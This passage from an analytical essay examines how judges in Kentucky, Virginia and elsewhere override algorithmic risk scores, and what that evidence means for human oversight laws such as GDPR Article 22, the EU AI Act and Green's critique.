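The weaker judges also overreacted to frightening events. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. It is hard to think of a legitimate goal that would justify detaining one person because of what another did.

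#### Whether this answers Stevenson and Doleac

Angelova and colleagues' results answer much of the argument that judges underperformed in bail decisions because they were merciful towards the young. If that were the reason, judges should look much better when the comparison includes only young defendants, because leniency towards the whole group wouldn't affect who within it goes free. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm separately by defendants' age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The results were similar when they counted only new arrests, only missed court dates or only violent crime, so judges were not just concentrating on the worst outcomes. The more accurate judges also tended to be racially fairer, so the weaker judges were not sacrificing accuracy for fairness.

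The judges may still have had other motives, such as favoring parents or people with jobs, and comparing defendants within age groups would not remove the effect of those preferences. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that judges who pursue goals the law forbids fall short of their legal mandate without necessarily predicting badly. But these judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to form a detailed view of what a defendant deserved. Misprediction is the most plausible explanation for most of the gap.

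The same verdict is hard to apply to Virginia. Angelova and colleagues distinguish bail from sentencing, where judges may pursue several goals and a risk score covers only some of them. A Virginia judge who gave a young thief probation was using discretion that the law allowed. Virginia's overrides could contain just as many bad predictions, but the method used to find them in bail cases would also count decisions based on mercy or retribution as errors.

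### The effect of a recommendation on its own

Judges may also override to protect themselves, a goal few people would defend even though it doesn't involve a prediction error. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could look for this in Kentucky because the state added recommendations in June 2011 without changing the predictions. High-risk defendants, who got no recommendation for leniency, were the comparison group. If judges had been harsh only because they misjudged risk, a recommendation without a new prediction should have made no difference.

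Albright reports that the recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the line between moderate and high risk, while the March 2024 draft puts the increase at about 50%. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, the draft gives an increase of 10 to 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges political cover. Respect for the legislature's wishes could have produced the same change, and it is hard to tell from the bail records which explanation is right.

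Stevenson's four-point rise in releases is smaller than these numbers, but it measures people who got out of jail, whereas Albright counted bail orders. If 10 to 15 points is an increase of about half, judges had been granting lenient bail in only 20–30% of these cases, and they still required money in most of them afterwards. Albright's data also end in 2013, before much of the effect had faded. The comparison with high-risk defendants may add to the difference too. In Virginia, judges became harsher towards people without a recommendation for leniency. If Kentucky's judges did the same, the gap between the groups would overstate how much more lenient they became overall.

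Albright found a racial gap among Kentucky defendants with the same risk score. It arose mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, rather than because individual judges treated their own Black and white defendants differently. A statewide racial gap in overrides can therefore appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants with the same score alike. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in more racially mixed places, which would make the gap partly a result of local politics.

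### Scores that were wrong by their own standard

All of these studies have to infer which recommendations were bad. A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a more direct test. Child welfare staff there use a risk algorithm to help screen calls, and for a time the system miscalculated some of the scores it displayed. Researchers could later work out the correct scores, so they knew which ones had been wrong without having to decide what the goals of child welfare should be.

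Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova analyzed these cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. This is some of the best evidence that people can catch an algorithm's errors in real work. But conditions were favorable, because the staff could look up a family's records themselves, so a score built on faulty inputs might well look odd to them. An algorithm that calculates correctly but gives too much weight to poverty, for example, would produce no such mismatch between score and records.

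### Other tools, judges and laws

Better statistics alone may not make judges much more likely to follow a modern system than Virginia's checklist from 2002. In the mid-Atlantic city, a machine-learning model lowered misconduct by only 0.4 points compared with the simple checklist. How much the defendants differ from one another matters more. Virginia's defendants had similar records and were hard to rank, while many comparisons are easy for a tool that covers everyone from teenagers to elderly prisoners, so judges have more reason to trust its scores. These results are also poor evidence about systems that read whole case files or give written reasons, since an official may find those harder to dismiss than a ticked box.

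The judges' incentives were also unusual. Virginia's judges answer to the legislature, which since 2009 has formally considered their compliance with the sentencing guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them, and Kentucky's judges face elections. A benefits officer or loan reviewer has less to fear from a single notorious case, and may override an algorithm for different reasons or rarely do so.

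The law can also discourage overrides. Stevenson and Doleac think risk assessment is unlikely to be an effective way to implement reform without "a meaningful penalty" for departing from the recommendations. But most of the Virginia judges in the survey opposed even having to explain in writing why they departed from a recommendation for a low-risk offender.

New Jersey went further in 2017, when it almost eliminated money bail and introduced a new risk assessment. A judge there can't keep someone in jail just by setting bail they can't afford. The prosecutor has to request detention, and the judge has to hold a hearing. The state's pretrial jail population fell by more than 40% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018. A good part of that fall came before the law took effect, and so much changed at once that the fall can't be attributed to the risk score. But the contrast with Kentucky,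 where judges could still require money whenever they liked, suggests that the rules around a score matter more than the score itself.

Evidence from Texas suggests that judges' discretion does not always cancel out a reform. Carly Will Sloan, George Naufal and Heather Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked into jail just before and just after a large county adopted risk scores for bail. Judges kept the final say, yet they released more people without requiring money, and pretrial detention fell, mostly among poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, though there were signs of a small rise in nonviolent offenses. The comparison covers the period right around adoption, which is when judges in Kentucky and Virginia responded most to their own tools.

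## How the findings are used in arguments about human oversight laws

Human oversight laws are based on the assumption that a person who can overrule an algorithm will do so when it is wrong. Stevenson is one of the few researchers to have measured what officials with this power did over several years, and people with quite different views of government algorithms cite her results.

### What oversight rules require

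Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under a literal reading, an agency can avoid this restriction by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer produces. European regulators have tried to close this gap with guidance that the employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The judges in Kentucky and Virginia would easily pass that test, since they often overrode recommendations.

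The EU's AI Act requires more for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and to disregard or reverse its output, and they must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite problem, officials rejecting advice they should have taken, which is much closer to what Kentucky's legislature encountered.

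These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, for the Act's eight listed categories of high-risk use, but didn't change them (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act takes full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but the delay also gives regulators another year to work out what effective oversight would look like.

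American courts have relied on judges' discretion instead. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment. The developer kept its method secret, so Loomis could not check how COMPAS had used facts such as his gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as they used their own discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. According to *Assessing Risk*, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the due process question open.

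### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks it is a mistake to require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on disputed risk assessments. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

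Green starts from the premise that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. Some reject good advice, and others defer too much. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. The usual remedies don't help much. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persists after training. Green also sees a contradiction in adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than an agency's staff, then asking the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

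Green infers from this that oversight rules legitimize bad tools. An agency can answer any objection to an algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, and can blame that person if something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though the department's leaders had chosen a system with known problems. Green adds that good oversight would not fix this, because a tool that violates people's rights does so even when a careful official supervises it.

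Green concludes that the burden of proof should fall on the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to show in writing that the decision is suitable for one, that the tool is trustworthy, and that staff can oversee it in practice. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green calls this institutional oversight, as distinct from a person checking individual outputs.

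### What Green takes from Stevenson

Green cites Stevenson's Kentucky article and a 2021 draft of the Virginia paper, among other sources, for two claims about American judges. First, he argues that judges often depart from algorithmic advice, but "typically in detrimental ways", by overriding recommendations for release, which raises detention rates. Second, he argues that judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing risk assessments widens racial gaps in pretrial detention. Green uses both claims again to criticize *Loomis*.

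Kentucky's data clearly support the claim that overrides are frequent, because judges there routinely overruled the default of release without money bail. These overrides "inflated" detention compared with always following the default, but at first slightly fewer people stayed in jail than before the reform. The data are good evidence that judges' discretion canceled most of the benefit the legislature expected, but not that giving judges a score made things worse than having no score.

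The Virginia study fits Green's wording less well. It concerns sentences after conviction, so it offers no direct evidence about pretrial detention. In the 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac also found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. In another abstract of the paper, on SSRN, the online repository to which Green's citation points, they write more bluntly that the tool "neither exacerbated nor ameliorated" existing disparities. The 2021 draft is unlikely to have reported the opposite.

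Green's claim about defendants with the same score is better supported. Virginia's judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, and racial gaps grew among the judges who responded most to the tool. Albright, whom Green also cites, is the better source for bail, though the racial gap in Kentucky arose mostly because judges in different places responded differently.

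Green also omits the clearest pattern in Virginia judges' overrides, which is leniency towards the young. Some people would call this leniency detrimental because young people reoffend more, but sentencing a 19-year-old involves conflicting goals, and Green argues elsewhere in the same article that human judgment matters most in such decisions. In their 2024 article, Stevenson and Doleac describe the overrides as "suggestive of alternative objectives", which is a different explanation from incompetence.

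Other findings from Virginia support Green's argument better than the racial claim does. The tool could only recommend leniency, yet judges became harsher towards people who scored above the cutoff. Nobody planned this, and a rule that only preserves judges' discretion does nothing to prevent it. Young defendants' sentences also rose relative to older defendants' after the tool was introduced, despite the leniency they received. This fits Green's point that a risk score leads people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

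### How much of Green's argument survives

Green's premise that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is too broad. Green acknowledges one exception, the child welfare staff in Allegheny County who were less likely to follow miscalculated scores, but treats it as an outlier. A follow-up study by Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller when staff made decisions with the algorithm than they would have been under the algorithm alone. Introducing the tool didn't change disparities. Someone who worries mainly about biased algorithms should count this as a success for human discretion.

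Results from bail courts are mixed. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges made worse decisions than the algorithm. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review describes a randomized trial of a different bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, whose recommendations were worse than the decisions judges made alone. The tool classified too many defendants as likely to reoffend and would have led to unnecessary cash bail, so judges would often have been right to overrule it.

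The findings still support a narrower premise, that legislators shouldn't assume a right to override will improve decisions, because it only sometimes does. This weakens the case for a law that treats a human's final say as a safeguard in itself.

It is also enough to support much of Green's conclusion about evidence. If the value of oversight depends on the tool, the official and the setting, an agency should have to investigate all three. Stevenson and Doleac make a similar point in their 2019 working paper, observing that Virginia's results would have been hard to predict from simulations.

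Stevenson's studies measure what judges did, not what the public thought, so they don't test the claim that oversight rules legitimize bad tools. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for that claim. It reports two experiments with 7,651 participants, who rated the fairness of decisions about bail, sentencing and arbitration. In some cases a human decided alone, in others an algorithm did, and in the rest a human decided after seeing what an algorithm recommended. People generally see decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. Giving a human the final say eliminated this gap, even when the human barely scrutinized the recommendation.

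The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look acceptable.

This is close to what Green predicted. The experiments measured only how fair a decision seemed, and a decision can seem fairer to the public without becoming more accurate or less biased. Participants mostly didn't care how carefully the human reviewed the case. This weakens the argument that people are right to value a human decision for its own sake because a judge can listen to a defendant and answer for the result. Green's argument also depends on people supporting a government's decision to adopt such a tool, and the experiments don't show whether they would.

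On this evidence, the public would probably have been about as comfortable with Virginia's system whether or not its judges looked at the scores.

### Other uses of the Virginia findings

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms linked to AI systems, lists the Virginia tool under the headline "Virginia Courts' Algorithmic Recidivism Risk Assessment Failed to Lower Incarceration Rates". The entry reproduces the SSRN abstract by Stevenson and Doleac, and the headline matches their result. The checklist produced the scores it was designed to produce, and incarceration stayed level because of how judges and prosecutors responded to them. But the headline makes this sound like a malfunction, and someone searching the database for faulty algorithms could easily conclude that the tool was defective.

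The Equal Justice Initiative gives a misleading account of the tool's racial effects. It reports that after Virginia adopted the tool, Black defendants were four percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than equivalent white defendants, and their sentences were 17% longer. The 17% matches the working paper's figure for the half of judges who responded most strongly to the tool. Without that qualification, the figure appears to apply to the whole state, where Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of a change. The organization may have relied on an earlier draft. Green also attributes a larger racial effect to the Virginia tool than the 2019 paper supports.

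According to Tulane University's account of Ho's later Virginia study, the recommendations reduced the gap between men's and women's sentences, even though judges appeared to misapply them by race. The tool may therefore have reduced the gender disparity while leaving the racial disparity in place.

*Risk Assessment as Policy*, an article about immigration detention, uses the override rates more carefully. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a risk assessment that recommends whether to detain or release immigrants, and they almost never override a recommendation to detain. For comparison, the article notes that Virginia's judges rejected 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. The 57% figure matches the working paper. The 27% figure is well above the 16% that the working paper reports for higher-risk defendants, possibly because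 it comes from a later version with a different sample.

The comparison holds whichever figure is right. The article suggests that ICE officers may comply because they lack the independence of judges. If so, changing the tool's recommendations could change detention policy without any public announcement. Both ICE officers and Virginia judges would count as humans in the loop under a law that only required a person to make the final decision. Stevenson's findings are a poor guide to how officials behave when their superiors can discipline them for disagreeing with the tool.

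Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the Virginia study for nearly the opposite purpose from Green's. They take the high rate of overrides and the tool's declining influence over time as reassurance for lawyers who fear that algorithms cause automation bias. This can be true even if Green's criticism is right, because judges may resist an algorithm but do so badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the decline accurately, but it was observed for one tool in one state, and they call for more long-term studies themselves.

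They conclude more broadly that risk assessments have had modest effects at most. In a trial of the Public Safety Assessment covering 1,891 cases, judges who received recommendations followed them 70% of the time, yet their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who received none. A review of 21 articles that they summarize found little evidence that risk assessments affect racial groups differently, although few of the studies were of high quality. This is another reason to doubt Green's general claim that introducing such tools worsens racial disparities, but it doesn't contradict the finding that particular judges or places apply them unequally.

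According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the 2024 article also includes a tentative estimate that full compliance would have reduced incarceration but slightly increased reoffending. The estimate assumes that people in jail would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for jailing the people they did, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

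### Stevenson's remedies and Green's

Stevenson and her coauthors are mostly concerned with why judges don't carry out the policy attached to a score. One remedy is to penalize judges for departing from the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac expect risk assessment to be a weak tool for reform without such a penalty, which could range from a duty to explain the departure to automatic review by a higher court. A stronger penalty leaves the judge less control over the final decision, and in Virginia much of the burden would have fallen on young defendants. A legislature that wants fewer people in prison might accept that, but it should know about it beforehand.

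They also point to the pressures of reelection and reappointment. If judges override recommendations for release because they fear a scandal, changing how states select and retain judges might achieve more than improving the score. The obvious changes would be longer terms or reappointment by a body less exposed to public anger. The results from Kentucky and Virginia don't show whether this would work, because judges often overrode recommendations under both states' systems.

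Stevenson and the economist Bo Cowgill warn against adjusting risk scores to steer judges towards a policy goal. For example, if officials who want fewer teenagers in jail quietly subtract points from every teenager's score, judges who notice can no longer tell whether a low score reflects low risk or the officials' policy. They may then ignore the scores altogether, or cite a score when it supports what they already wanted to do.

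Kentucky avoided this problem in 2011 because it changed the recommendation without changing the prediction. A judge who disagreed with the new policy could still learn from the score. Keeping the recommendation separate from the prediction also makes the policy easier to debate, because anyone can see where officials set the cutoff and argue for moving it.

Green's remedy applies earlier, when an agency decides whether to have an algorithm at all. Green would rule out an untrustworthy tool if the decision also needs a lot of human discretion. Virginia's tool might well meet both conditions. It could sort many defendants by risk, but its scores explained only a tiny fraction of the variation in reoffending, and judges had to weigh punishment and rehabilitation as well as risk. Green would therefore oppose a penalty for disobeying it. The question is more open for Stevenson and Doleac, because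 their simulation suggests that obedience would have reduced incarceration even with a weak tool. Much of that reduction would have come from the rule that people below the cutoff stay out of jail, and a legislature could write such a rule without predicting anyone's behavior.

Bail is harder to classify under Green's scheme. Green thinks algorithms may suit decisions that depend only on a prediction, and the law in the city Angelova and colleagues studied comes close to making bail that kind of decision. But Green thinks judges deciding bail must balance more factors than a risk assessment contains. Whether an agency could justify a bail algorithm would therefore depend partly on which factors judges should consider, a legal and moral question that experiments can't settle.

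The requirement to test how officials use a tool is the best part of Green's proposal, though such tests would miss some of what went wrong in Virginia. A laboratory study can't reproduce a judge's fear of losing reappointment, and a short trial would have measured the tool's influence at its peak. Green does ask agencies to keep monitoring how a tool is used after adopting it. He cites Stevenson's Kentucky article, accurately this time, as evidence that judges' use of a tool can change.

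Democratic approval looks less promising. Elected representatives had already backed the tools in Kentucky and Virginia, but they lacked good information about how judges would respond. Chen and colleagues' results add a further worry, because if people consider a decision fair as soon as a human signs it, they may approve a tool for the reason Green thinks is mistaken.
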